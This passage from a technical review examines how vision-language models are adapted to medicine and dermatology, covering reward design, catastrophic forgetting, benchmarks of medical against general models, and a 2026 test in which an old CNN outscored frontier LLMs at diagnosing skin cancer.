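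Google trained MedGemma on a much broader mixture of data. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, Google used its 51,049 labelled skin images, covering 210 conditions, to train the encoder, pretrain the combined model and carry out reinforcement learning. Labels can teach a model the names of diseases but not how to describe a lesion. Google also dropped two medical question sets, PathVQA and MedVQA, because of possible quality problems. Google's skin AUC of 0.881 came from the encoder alone, so it does not measure what the language model learned. Google froze the encoder for the later version described in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*.

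*Skin-R1* (2025) starts from a smaller and better-documented source, the chapters on skin tumours in the textbook *Fitzpatrick's Dermatology*. Its developers collected 220 pictures with their diagnoses and used GPT-4.1-mini to extract diagnostic rules from the text. One rule is that a rough surface and a "stuck-on" appearance indicate seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. They used this material to build 2,020 reasoning texts for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. In 220 of the texts, the reasoning goes directly from the signs to the diagnosis. Another 900 compare the diagnosis with a similar disease and keep it, and the remaining 900 begin with one diagnosis and switch to another.

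As published, the procedure for the 900 texts that switch diagnoses attaches the second diagnosis to the picture of the first disease, so these texts end with the wrong answer. This may be a notation error, but if the code does the same, almost half of the texts train the model on a wrong label.

Textbook rules also mix visible signs with the patient's history, so a model that reasons from them can still invent a history. In one test, Skin-R1 correctly called a lesion benign but added that it "began as a pinpoint dot in early childhood", which no photograph can show. The model had just quoted a rule for one kind of mole, and the phrase closely follows that rule.

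DermoGPT's training set is far larger. Ru and colleagues used 646,018 of their 772,675 machine-written items for training and held back the rest, mainly for tests. The items come in five formats: a free description of the lesion, a list of standard features, a reasoned diagnosis, a choice among diagnoses, and a series of choices that narrows from broad disease groups to specific diseases. The team froze the main weights of Qwen3-VL's language model, added rank-64 adapters, and trained the image encoder and connecting layer directly. The encoder's learning rate was one-fiftieth of the adapters' rate, which limits how much its features can change.

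The prompt for Gemini's reasoning texts included the confirmed diagnosis, so Gemini had to justify an answer it already had. DermoGPT has to find the diagnosis itself. Texts written to justify a known diagnosis will tend to include the signs that fit it and leave out those that don't, which are often what a doctor needs to notice.

### Rewarding whole answers

The answer loss compares the model with one reference text, token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers of its own, a program scores each one, and training makes the better answers more probable. Skin-R1 and DermoGPT both use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares answers to the same question:

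Aⱼ = (rⱼ − μ)/s

Here rⱼ is the reward for answer *j*, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive Aⱼ and lowers that of the others. If every answer earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. Partial credit helps avoid this.

Skin-R1's reward gives 1 point for the required format, up to 0.75 for the diagnosis and 0.25 for correctly calling the lesion benign, malignant or precancerous. The diagnosis earns partial credit according to its place in a tree of diseases. For a superficial spreading melanoma, the path is neoplasm, melanocytic, melanoma, superficial spreading melanoma. The answer "melanoma" is the third of four steps, so it earns 0.75 × 3/4 = 0.5625. A diagnosis outside this path earns no points for the diagnosis. Calling a melanoma benign loses the same 0.25 as calling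 a mole malignant, although the first mistake is far more dangerous.

DermoGPT's reward also scores the features that the model lists before its diagnosis:

R = R_acc + S_hier + g · S_morph + R_fmt

In an invented example, the picture shows psoriasis and the reference features are plaque, scale and erythema (redness). The model writes eight answers, all of which list plaque, scale and crust. The diagnosis is psoriasis in one answer, lichen planus in one, eczema in four and a fungal infection in two.

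R_acc is 1 for the right diagnosis and 0 for any other. R_fmt is 1 if the answer follows the required format, as all eight answers do here.

S_hier measures how close the diagnosis is to the truth in the tree of diseases. It is twice the number of steps their two paths share, divided by the paths' total length. Suppose psoriasis and lichen planus each have a path of three steps and share the first two. Lichen planus then scores 2 × 2/6 = 0.67. If eczema shares only the first step, it scores 0.33. The infection scores 0 because it is on another branch.

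S_morph compares the two lists of features:

S_morph = TP/(TP + 0.7 FP + 0.3 FN)

TP is the total weight of the features in both the answer and the reference, FP is the total for features only in the answer, and FN is the total for features only in the reference. Features that are unusually common in the true disease weigh more. If both lists include scale (weight 4) and plaque (3), only the answer includes crust (1), and only the reference includes erythema (2), then TP = 7, FP = 1 and FN = 2, and S_morph = 7/8.3 = 0.84.

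The gate g reduces the credit for features when the diagnosis is poor. With m as the group's median S_hier, which is 0.33 here, the gate is

g = 1/(1 + exp(−10(S_hier − m)))

This gives almost 1 for psoriasis, 0.97 for lichen planus, 0.5 for eczema and 0.03 for the infection.

| Diagnosis | Answers | R_acc | S_hier | g · S_morph | R_fmt | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1 | 3.84 | +2.27 |
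| Lichen planus | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1 | 2.48 | +0.66 |
| Eczema | 4 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 1 | 1.76 | −0.20 |
| Fungal infection | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 1 | 1.03 | −1.06 |

The format point is the same for every answer, so it does not affect A. Training strongly favours the psoriasis answer. It also slightly favours lichen planus because that answer, though wrong, was a better guess than most.

All eight answers describe the picture equally well, but the features earn 0.84 points in one answer and 0.03 in another. Ru and colleagues added the gate to stop the model from earning points by listing stock features alongside a wrong diagnosis. But the gate also gives almost no points to an accurate description that leads to a wrong diagnosis.

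No part of this reward compares the answer with the picture, and the reference features came from Gemini, so the model can lose points for a correct answer. If Gemini missed redness on dark skin and listed only plaque and scale, an answer that also omitted the redness would get an S_morph of 1, while one that correctly included it would get 7/(7 + 0.7 × 2) = 0.83.

The reward also does not test whether the features support the diagnosis or whether the reasoning makes sense. A model could recognise psoriasis from an irrelevant cue, such as the style of photograph one clinic uses, then list the usual features of psoriasis and receive nearly the full reward. *Skin-R1* acknowledges a similar limit in its own reward, which covers only the final answer. If the answer with the invented childhood history had come up in training, it would not have lost any reward for that sentence.

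Ru and colleagues tested what each part of their reward contributes. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers out of 100 without access to the images.

| Training | Free description | Features and description | Reasoning | Reasoning with features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.7 | 49.1 | 62.6 | 63.3 |
| Reward for accuracy and format only | 35.1 | 41.2 | 61.3 | 59.9 |
| Full reward without S_morph | 39.7 | 48.1 | 65.4 | 65.3 |
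| Full reward without the gate | 43.3 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 63.9 |
| Full reward | 43.9 | 59.3 | 66.0 | 65.5 |

Rewarding only accuracy and format made all four scores worse. The feature term clearly improved the descriptions, but it raised the two reasoning scores by less than a point. This is weak support for the idea that better descriptions lead to better reasoning. In multiple-choice diagnosis, the whole reinforcement learning stage raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.0% on familiar collections and from 64.2% to 65.3% on others.

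Reinforcement learning did more for Skin-R1. After the textbook stage alone, its accuracy was 47.4% on the collections used in training and 51.5% on others. Reinforcement learning alone gave 58.4% and 56.7%, and the two stages together gave 63.9% and 71.7%. Replacing partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward barely changed accuracy on the training collections but lowered it on the others from 71.7% to 63.9%. The other collections include the ISIC 2018 and 2019 challenge sets, which draw on two of the collections in Skin-R1's training data, so some of the test pictures may also have been in the training data.

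### How new training damages old skills

A language model uses the same weights to answer questions about rashes, chest X-rays and tax forms. Fine-tuning on skin questions changes those weights to reduce the loss on skin questions, and that loss does not measure the damage to answers on other subjects. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting.

A model with a single weight *w* shows how training on one task can undo training on another. Suppose its loss is (w − 1)² on radiology and (w − 3)² on skin. After training on radiology, w = 1. Further training on skin alone moves w to 3, which reduces the skin loss to 0 but raises the radiology loss from 0 to 4. A real model has billions of weights and can often find values that suit both tasks, but training on skin alone minimizes only the skin loss, so it may not find them.

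Wang and colleagues measured this in MedGemma by fine-tuning it with ten passes through 3,100 Fitzpatrick17k pictures, then testing it on 451 radiology questions from the VQA-RAD dataset. Closed questions have a short list of possible answers, such as yes or no, and open ones do not. Token recall is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer.

| Test | Before | After | Change in points |
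|---|---|---|---|
| Skin diagnosis, 20 diseases | 16.73% | 47.32% | +30.59 |
| Radiology, closed questions | 70.92% | 65.88% | −5.04 |
| Radiology, open questions | 37.50% | 22.50% | −15.00 |
| Radiology, token recall | 49.96% | 27.43% | −22.53 |

The drop on open questions is too large to be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 75 correct answers out of 200 before fine-tuning and 45 after. That would leave 251 closed questions, so few that a five-point drop could be partly due to chance.

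MedGemma may still have its knowledge of radiology despite these figures. Ten passes through a task whose answers are disease names may have taught it to answer briefly, which would lower token recall and could lower its scores on open questions. If so, a different prompt or a little retraining might restore its performance. Either way, a hospital using the model as it stands would get worse answers.

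Narrow training may have weakened a more basic skill in SkinVL, the ability to follow instructions. *Skin-R1* reports that one version of SkinVL gave no usable answer in 42.9% of cases, even with a simplified prompt, compared with 0.2% for a general LLaVA model. But Ru and colleagues obtained 57.2% accuracy from the same version on four-option questions, so the failure depends heavily on how the question is asked.

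### Mixed data, adapters and frozen models

One remedy is to keep some of the old data in the training mix, which researchers call replay. In the one-weight example, if a share λ of the training is on radiology, *w* settles at 3 − 2λ. An even split gives *w* = 2 and a loss of 1 on each task, so replay gives up some of the new skill to keep some of the old. Google mixed in Gemma 3's original data when it pretrained MedGemma, much as it had for the encoder. But replay protects the old skill only while it continues. Wang and colleagues started from a model that Google had trained with replay, and it still got worse at radiology once they fine-tuned it on skin alone.

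Adapters protect a model's existing abilities less than their small size suggests. The radiology scores fell even though the team used rank-8 adapters. The adapters may not be the only cause, because the team also trained the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, which affects every task. The team also chose the settings for accuracy on skin tasks, and gentler settings might have preserved more of the radiology performance.

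The main advantage of an adapter is that the user can remove it. Without BA, W is the same as before, so a hospital could load the skin adapter for skin questions and leave it out for the rest. In this case, it would also have to restore the old token table. In SkinCLIP-VL, Lu and colleagues combine adapters with a frozen image encoder specifically to avoid forgetting. Freezing preserves the encoder's features, but the adapted language model may still use them differently. SkinCLIP-VL's balanced accuracy of 85.0% on a skin collection outside its training data is encouraging, but it does not measure performance in other fields.

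GRPO's penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model also offers some protection. But training applies the penalty only to answers about skin. For Skin-R1, the earlier version is the model after its textbook training, so the penalty can't restore anything the model lost in that first stage.

Freezing all of a model's weights prevents forgetting. Wang and colleagues tried this with MedGemma. They fitted a probe to eight labelled pictures of each disease, then prompted the frozen model to choose among the probe's top five candidates.

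| Dataset | MedGemma alone | Fine-tuned on all labels | Frozen, with the probe's shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 16.5% | 39.5% | 35.6% |
| eSkinHealth | 13.4% | 60.3% | 42.1% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 16.7% | 47.3% | 37.8% |
| SD-260 | 10.8% | 39.5% | 42.3% |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 80.3% |

The frozen model, which used far fewer labels, did better than the fine-tuned one on two datasets and worse on three. Its Fitzpatrick17k result needs caution because the paper also gives 28.3%, apparently for the same method. Its PAD-UFES-20 result needs caution too, because accuracy rose by 33 points even though the dataset has only six diseases and a shortlist of five removes just one. The probe may often have removed the wrong answer MedGemma gave most.

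## Whether medical adaptation beats general models

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning raised MedGemma's accuracy on 20 skin diseases from 17% to 47%. But MedGemma was already a medical model when it scored 17%, so the gain came from training on that task, not from broad medical training. People who claim that medical models beat general ones often confuse these two effects. Comparing a medical model with its base model measures the effect of broad medical training. Comparing a model before and after it trains on the tested task measures the effect of task training, which is usually much larger. A hospital choosing a product needs a third comparison, between a specialised model and the strongest general model it could use instead.

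### A medical model and its base

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models and two medical VLMs with the general models they came from. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to ten language models and added questions about clinical notes and a round of fine-tuning. Each medical model has the same design and size as its general counterpart and differs only in its medical training. The VLM pairs are LLaVA-Med with the first version of LLaVA, and Med-Flamingo with OpenFlamingo. Both medical VLMs were trained on PubMed articles, and Med-Flamingo was also trained on medical textbooks.

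A model's score can change with trivial details of the prompt, such as the punctuation after the word "Question", so the team chose a prompt for each model separately. They generated ten random prompt formats, added a default one, and drew ten sets of three worked examples to put before the question. Before the test, they tried all 110 combinations on a separate set of questions and kept the one that gave the model its highest accuracy. For tests without worked examples, they chose only among the 11 formats. If a medical model's developers had recommended a format, the team used it.

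The comparison used a bootstrap to test whether the gap between two models could be due to chance. Each of 10,000 resamples drew questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it had as many questions as the original. The gap on each resample was the medical model's accuracy minus the base model's. If the middle 95% of the gaps all lay above zero, the medical model won; if they all lay below zero, the base model won; otherwise the two tied.

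| Models and test | Medical model wins | Tie | Base model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLMs, no worked examples | 6.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| VLMs, three worked examples | 6.3% | 81.3% | 12.5% |
| VLMs, after fine-tuning both | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| Language models, exam questions, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Language models, clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Language models, exam questions, after fine-tuning both | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
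| Language models, clinical notes, after fine-tuning both | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

The medical VLMs showed no consistent gain in any setting. The fine-tuning row tests whether a medical model is at least a better starting point for further training, and it covers only six comparisons (two pairs of models on three sets of questions). Med-Flamingo won one, by 3.5 points on pathology questions, LLaVA-Med lost one, and the other four were ties.

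The result on clinical notes, which looks the most damaging, covers only three of the eight sets of note questions, because long notes left no room in the prompt for worked examples in the others. Two of the three sets test whether a model knows what an abbreviation in a note stands for, and the third tests whether it can tell if a statement follows from a passage. The win and loss rates of 26.7% and 56.7% represent 8 wins and 17 losses out of 30. These results suggest that training on journal articles did not help models read doctors' shorthand, but they provide little evidence about diagnosis.

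Some of the losses also came more from failing to follow instructions than from weaker medical knowledge. When Jeong and colleagues forced the language models to answer with one of the option letters, the medical models' losses on exam questions given without worked examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and their wins rose from 9.0% to 16.9%. Narrow training can damage skills a model learned earlier, and medical training had evidently made some of these models worse at answering in the required form. For the VLMs, forcing a letter mostly turned losses into ties.

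Medical adaptation did help the language models on exam questions when both models in each pair were fine-tuned. The medical model never lost to the general one, but its average lead was only 1.6 points. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the gains are so small because most of the medical models trained mainly on PubMed, which is often already included in the collections commonly used to pretrain general models.

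### How a shared prompt creates a false gain

The developers of these medical models had generally reported improvements. According to Jeong and colleagues, however, none of the nine original reports tested whether the improvement could be due to chance, and three made no comparison with the base model. Evaluations also commonly give every model the same prompt, which favours whichever model the prompt was chosen for.

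Suppose the medical model scores 62% with prompt 1 and 57% with prompt 2, while its base scores 55% and 62%. At their best, the two are equal. A developer who picks the prompt that suits the new medical model will pick prompt 1, use it for both, and report a gain of seven points. In general, write M(p) and B(p) for the accuracy of the medical and base models with prompt p, and p_M and p_B for the prompts that suit each of them best. The gap with the shared prompt is then

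M(p_M) − B(p_M) = [M(p_M) − B(p_B)] + [B(p_B) − B(p_M)]

The first bracket is the gap between the models when each uses its own best prompt. The second is how much the base model loses by using another model's prompt. This loss can't be negative, because p_B is by definition the base model's best prompt, so any error favours the medical model. This is exactly true for the questions used to choose the prompts and approximately true for the test.

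The choice of prompt can reverse the conclusion about which model is better. Clinical Camel, a medical language model built on Llama 2, beat Llama 2 on 6 of 11 sets of exam questions and lost on none when both models used Clinical Camel's best prompt. When each model used its own best prompt, Clinical Camel won on none and lost on four. On one of those sets, apart from the worked examples, the two prompts differed mainly in the symbols around the words "Question" and "Answer".

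Ignoring chance adds a second error. With three worked examples and a separately chosen prompt, LLaVA-Med had a statistically significant lead on one of eight sets of picture questions. Counting any lead, however small, would have raised that to five. Without worked examples, making both errors raises the two medical VLMs' share of wins from 6.3% (1 of 16 comparisons) to 62.5% (10 of 16), with the same models and questions.

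### Small tests, old models and a repeat in 2026

The ties in the VLM results are weaker evidence than the wins and losses. Five of the eight image-question datasets have only 25 test questions each, and ten of the 16 VLM comparisons used these datasets. If exactly one of two models is right on eight of the 25 questions, the margin of error on their accuracy gap is about 22 percentage points, so even a useful gain would usually count as a tie. The evidence against a large gain comes mainly from the other three datasets, VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA, where the paired models' accuracies were mostly close. PathVQA has 3,391 test questions, enough to detect a gap of about two points.

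Two pairs of VLMs from 2023 are also weak evidence for a general conclusion, as Jeong and colleagues acknowledge for their fine-tuning result. They tested only questions with a fixed set of answers, fine-tuned adapters or selected parts of the models rather than every weight, and used radiology, pathology and exam images, with no dataset devoted to skin. Results for skin may differ, since dermatology training clearly helped CLIP in the Derm1M tests, though mostly by linking features it already had to disease names.

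In *MedProb*, a newer study of many more models, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) compared 14 medical VLMs with their general counterparts, including versions of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. They froze each model, gave it the picture, question and options, and recorded the numbers that each layer of the language model held for the last token of the prompt. Using up to 1,000 labelled questions, they then fitted a linear probe to predict the right option from those numbers rather than relying on the model's written answers.

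The medical model did better in eight pairs and worse in six. The median difference was 0.1 points in favour of medical training. Eleven of the 14 differences were smaller than 2.5 points, and differences that small are hard to tell from chance on test sets of a few hundred questions. MedGemma did worse than Gemma at both sizes tested, by 4.9 points with 4 billion weights and by 1.0 with 27 billion.

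The largest gain, 11.3 points, went to MediX-R1, a small medical model, and its larger version gained 3.7. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning shapes a model's internal features better than ordinary fine-tuning. But they also list MediX-R1 among the models that had trained on the training questions of the same three tests, so the gain may come from training on the task. However, both versions of MedMO, which had also trained on those questions, did slightly worse than their base models, so the cause of MediX-R1's gain is still unclear.

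The same study includes ordinary prompted answers for some of these pairs. MedMO-8B averaged 66.3%, compared with 68.3% for its base, Qwen3-VL-8B. The larger MediX-R1 averaged 76.3%, compared with 73.4% for its base. These differences are small even though both medical models were trained on questions from these tests. On current evidence, broad medical training of a VLM brings little consistent improvement across tests, though it may help with a particular one.

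### Training on the task itself

*Kvasir-VQA-x1* gives a very different impression. It is a set of 159,549 questions and answers about 6,500 pictures from endoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the digestive tract with a camera. Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025) fine-tuned MedGemma and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL on most of these questions and tested them on the rest. They report that mean accuracy rose from around 30–45% before fine-tuning to 87% for MedGemma and 90% for Qwen.

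The published scores for each question type are lower than that. Their unweighted average over the 18 types is 77% and 80% after fine-tuning, against 23% and 40% before, so the gain is very large by either measure.

| Type of question | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | MedGemma, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any finding? | 0.4% | 31.7% | 100% | 64.6% | 100% |
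| How many instruments? | 24.7% | 35.6% | 95.3% | 74.5% | 95.2% |
| What type of polyp? | 6.6% | 8.1% | 65.1% | 11.3% | 68.0% |
| What colour is the abnormality? | 14.7% | 11.0% | 54.6% | 17.3% | 60.1% |
| Where is the abnormality? | 1.7% | 0.7% | 44.1% | 2.4% | 47.5% |
| Average of all 18 types | 21.1% | 23.5% | 76.9% | 39.6% | 79.6% |

In the table, Google's medical training, which separates MedGemma from Gemma 3, adds about two points, and MedGemma leads on only 10 of the 18 types. Training on the endoscopy questions adds another 53. Starting from a medical model gave no visible advantage, since the fine-tuned Qwen scored higher than the fine-tuned MedGemma. However, Qwen has almost twice as many weights as this MedGemma, and the grader was a language model from the Qwen family, which Gautam and colleagues warn may favour models from the same family.

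These results are compatible with those of Jeong and colleagues because the two kinds of training teach different things. Reading a million articles may teach a model what a polyp is, but to score well on this test it must also learn which answers the test's makers accept. The questions come from a short list of facts recorded about each picture, so the accepted answers about location or size follow the conventions of that record. A model that hasn't been trained on those conventions will be marked wrong for a sensible description in other words.

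The scores before fine-tuning support this reading. When asked whether there was any finding, a model guessing yes or no at random should be right about half the time, but Gemma 3 was right 0.4% of the time. Ignorance of endoscopy cannot explain a score that far below chance. More likely, the grader rejected the form of the answers or the model misunderstood what "finding" meant. The rise to exactly 100% also looks more like the result of learning a convention than of suddenly getting better at interpreting the images.

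Not all of the gain can be of this kind. MedGemma's score on polyp type rose from 8% to 65%, and a model needs some visual information to sort polyps into types, although knowing which types are common in the collection would also help. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found a similar jump on pathology questions without changing the model's weights. Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights answered 57.0% correctly when prompted, while a probe trained on its frozen layers reached 86.4%. Probes on three models exceeded 71% after training on only 50 labelled questions. Much of the benefit of task training seems to come from using information the general model had already extracted, though a probe can also learn patterns in the questions that don't depend on the image.

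Gautam and colleagues froze the image encoders and trained adapters in the language models, which took 23 to 31 hours on four to eight A100 processors. After fine-tuning, scores on location and colour remained near 50%, and the models reached only 29% and 33% on questions that asked only about a polyp's size. Judging size and position requires fine visual detail, which the frozen encoders may not have preserved.

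### What happens at another hospital

The fine-tuned endoscopy models were tested on images from the same collections they were trained on. Gautam and colleagues also tested them on altered images, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, slight cropping, and changes of up to 20% in brightness and contrast. Scores for similarity to the reference answers hardly changed, even for the version trained only on unaltered images. This check is useful, but a new hospital differs in many more ways. It may have different endoscopes, patients with a different mix of diseases, and doctors who describe the same polyp differently.

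The test data may also not have been fully separate from the training data. The article describes a training and a testing subset of the original pictures, but elsewhere guarantees only that no identical combination of picture and question appears in both. Since each picture has about 25 questions, that guarantee would still allow the same picture to appear in both sets with different questions. A model that learned in training that a picture shows one polyp and no instruments could then answer a reworded question about it from memory.

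Skin models have the same problem. DermoGPT and DermLIP both did clearly worse on pictures from outside their own collections. The conventions a model learns in task training help only where the same conventions apply. So the 87 to 90% is best read as what a hospital might achieve by fine-tuning a model on thousands of its own labelled pictures. A second hospital that downloads the finished model should expect a lower figure, and would have to test the model on its own cases to find out how much lower.

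### Specialists against larger general models

*How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come?* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested four medical and six general open VLMs on seven sets of medical questions. The table compares two sizes of Lingshu, a medical VLM, with three sizes of the general Qwen2.5-VL. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Test | Qwen 7B | Lingshu 7B | Qwen 32B | Lingshu 32B | Qwen 72B |
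|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpert | 23.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 31.1% | 30.0% |
| OmniMedVQA | 60.7% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 76.6% | 66.6% |
| PMC-VQA | 44.2% | 52.1% | 53.3% | 53.7% | 55.8% |
| PathVQA | 62.1% | 71.9% | 65.7% | 76.1% | 66.0% |
| MMMU, medical part | 53.8% | 63.9% | 70.8% | 63.5% | 70.8% |
| SLAKE | 60.7% | 80.3% | 73.3% | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| VQA-RAD | 62.6% | 65.7% | 70.4% | 63.0% | 68.4% |

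At 7 billion parameters, the medical model led on all seven tests, by 2 to 20 points. At 32 billion, it led on five and trailed by more than 7 points on the other two. It led the largest Qwen model on three tests and trailed it on four. Medical training seems to help about as much as using a larger general model, which makes it useful to people who can only run a small one.

This is the best evidence here in favour of medical VLMs, but it has the faults that Jeong and colleagues criticised. Liu and colleagues gave every model the same instruction, to reason step by step and put the answer in a box, and did not test whether the gaps could be due to chance. Those faults are unlikely to explain a 20-point lead on SLAKE. A more serious possibility is that the medical models may have trained on the test's own training questions, since Nourbakhsh and colleagues list several recent medical models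 that trained on SLAKE, PathVQA and VQA-RAD. The comparison also used only open general models with 3 to 72 billion weights, not the strongest commercial models of the time.

Evidence from other sources is also mixed. Nourbakhsh and colleagues cite 2026 work by Zhong and colleagues in which general VLMs matched or beat specialist medical ones on clinical tasks.

### A 2015 classifier against two models of 2026

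A recent skin cancer test used much stronger general models. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Inception v3, an image classifier Google first published in 2015, on 200 lesions. He deliberately chose an old network for the classifier and fine-tuned it for about 20 minutes on 68,011 skin pictures from the ISIC Archive, a large public collection.

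The lesions were drawn at random from MILK10k, a public dataset with a clinical close-up and a dermoscopic image of each lesion, with a fixed number of lesions for each diagnosis. Histopathology had confirmed every diagnosis. The general models received only the two images. They had to choose one of six diagnoses or "unsure", and decide whether the patient could go home without treatment or follow-up. The classifier scored both images and combined the results, giving most of the weight to the dermoscopic image.

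| Confirmed diagnosis | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrheic keratosis | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All | 200 | 84 | 85 | 125 |

The overall difference is not chance. The classifier named 62.5% of the lesions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 69%. The intervals for GPT-6 Astra (42%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (42.5%) run from about 35% to 49%. If the results came from separate groups of lesions, the classifier's lead of 20.5 points over GPT-6 Astra would have a margin of about 10 points either way. In fact all three read the same lesions, so the true margin depends on how often they were right about the same ones. Even in the least favourable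 case, with GPT-6 Astra right about all 75 lesions that the classifier missed, the lead would be about three times its standard error:

41 / √(116 + 75) = 3.0

Here 41 is the classifier's lead in lesions, 116 is the number of lesions that only the classifier would have named correctly, and 75 is the number that only GPT-6 Astra would have named correctly. The same calculation for Claude Fable 5.1 gives 2.9.

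There are too few melanomas to rank the models on those cases alone. The confidence intervals are 27% to 61% for the classifier, 14% to 44% for GPT-6 Astra and 22% to 54% for Claude Fable 5.1. The evidence that the classifier is better than GPT-6 Astra would be strongest if it had named all eight melanomas that GPT-6 Astra named, and five more. Even then, if two equally good models differed on five melanomas, one of them would name all five one time in 16, so the result would fall short of the usual standard of one in 20.

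Most of the classifier's lead came from harmless lesions. It recognised 63 of the 100 moles and seborrheic keratoses, against 29 for GPT-6 Astra and 39 for Claude Fable 5.1. It named 62 of the 100 lesions that needed treatment, against 55 for GPT-6 Astra and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. The seven-lesion gap between the classifier and GPT-6 Astra in this group could easily be due to chance.

Judged only by each model's top diagnosis, the classifier was more accurate than GPT-6 Astra but more likely to label a melanoma as harmless. It labeled 14 of the 30 melanomas as a mole or a seborrheic keratosis, while GPT-6 Astra gave at most eight a harmless label. Users can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold for melanoma. GPT-6 Astra labeled 75 lesions as basal cell carcinoma when only 25 were, which explains its perfect score on that disease. Fourteen of those 75 were melanomas. That is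 a bad mistake, but a patient told they have basal cell carcinoma will normally still get treatment or a biopsy.

Both general models also made dangerous mistakes. They misdiagnosed a thin melanoma on an ear as seborrheic keratosis and wrote that the patient could be discharged. The classifier identified the melanoma correctly. GPT-6 Astra misdiagnosed a pale melanoma as basal cell carcinoma with a stated confidence of 95%.

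### How far the result carries

The classifier had an advantage in its training data. The same organisation released MILK10k and the ISIC Archive. Lynch removed the test lesions, and every other picture of the same lesions or patients, from the training data, so the classifier could not have memorised them. But pictures from one organisation's collections may still resemble one another in equipment, framing and choice of cases. The test therefore compares a model trained for this task on pictures from the same organisation with two models that had no labelled examples in the prompt. Pictures from an unrelated clinic would be a harder test for the classifier and might narrow the gap.

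The sample was also unusually difficult. A doctor had found every mole in it suspicious enough to remove, so it contained none of the obviously harmless moles that make up most of what people photograph. General models that diagnose cancer too often do badly on suspicious moles like these and might do much better on ordinary ones. Half of the sample was cancerous or precancerous by design, so these figures don't measure how accurate the models would be in a clinic.

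Both general models ran at their default settings, with one prompt and without the patient's age or the lesion's history. More computing time, a few labelled examples or a better prompt might each raise their scores. By the standard of Jeong and colleagues, it would be fairer to choose a prompt separately for each model. But many people will use these models this way, so the test shows the results they would get. Both companies have released newer versions since October, and no repeat of the test with them had appeared by early December 2026.

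The result still matters despite these points. General models that were among the most capable in October 2026 did much worse than a small, old network on a task with six possible answers, because the network had been trained on that task. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that a linear probe on MedGemma's encoder beat the fine-tuned MedGemma at naming skin diseases. A classifier is hard to beat when the list of diagnoses is short and labelled pictures are plentiful.

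Specialised training can produce better models than an old classifier. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) summarises a study of everyday clinical cases in which a first-generation classifier reached 56.7% and PanDerm reached 72.2%. Those cases differ from Lynch's, so the figures can't be used to compare PanDerm with GPT-6 Astra.

A classifier and a general model can also work together, as when the probe gave the frozen MedGemma a shortlist of diagnoses. A hospital could likewise give a general model a classifier's probabilities along with the patient's history, but no one has tested whether that would improve on the classifier alone for these lesions.

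### Size, privacy and obsolescence

Accuracy is only one reason to adapt a model. Jeong and colleagues note that the strongest commercial models are expensive to use at scale, that the companies behind them disclose little about how they work, and that using them raises concerns about patients' data, which a hospital must usually send to the company. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send the data. Lynch's classifier is small enough to run in a phone's web browser, so the picture never leaves the phone. The smaller version of MedGemma has 4 billion weights and needs far less hardware than a model with 70 billion.

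These advantages come from a model being small and open, so general models such as Gemma and Qwen have them too. Privacy is therefore a reason to prefer a local model, but not in itself a reason to choose a medical one. The case for medical training is stronger where a hospital must use a small model and cannot make up for its weaknesses with size. Lingshu's results at 7 billion weights suggest this, as does the finding that the 4-billion-weight MedGemma and the larger Qwen performed nearly equally after both had trained on endoscopy.

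The main drawback of adapted models is that they go out of date quickly. When Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, the general version with 8 billion weights outperformed a medical model with 70 billion weights on a public ranking of medical question sets. That medical model had been built on Llama 2 only the year before. Jeong and colleagues describe a cycle in which each better general model is followed by a medical version. They also found that medical models built on newer bases tended to improve less on those bases. After fine-tuning on exam questions, the versions of Meditron, built on Llama 2, beat their bases on 75% of the sets, while the two versions of OpenBioLLM, built on Llama 3, did so on 50% and 25%.

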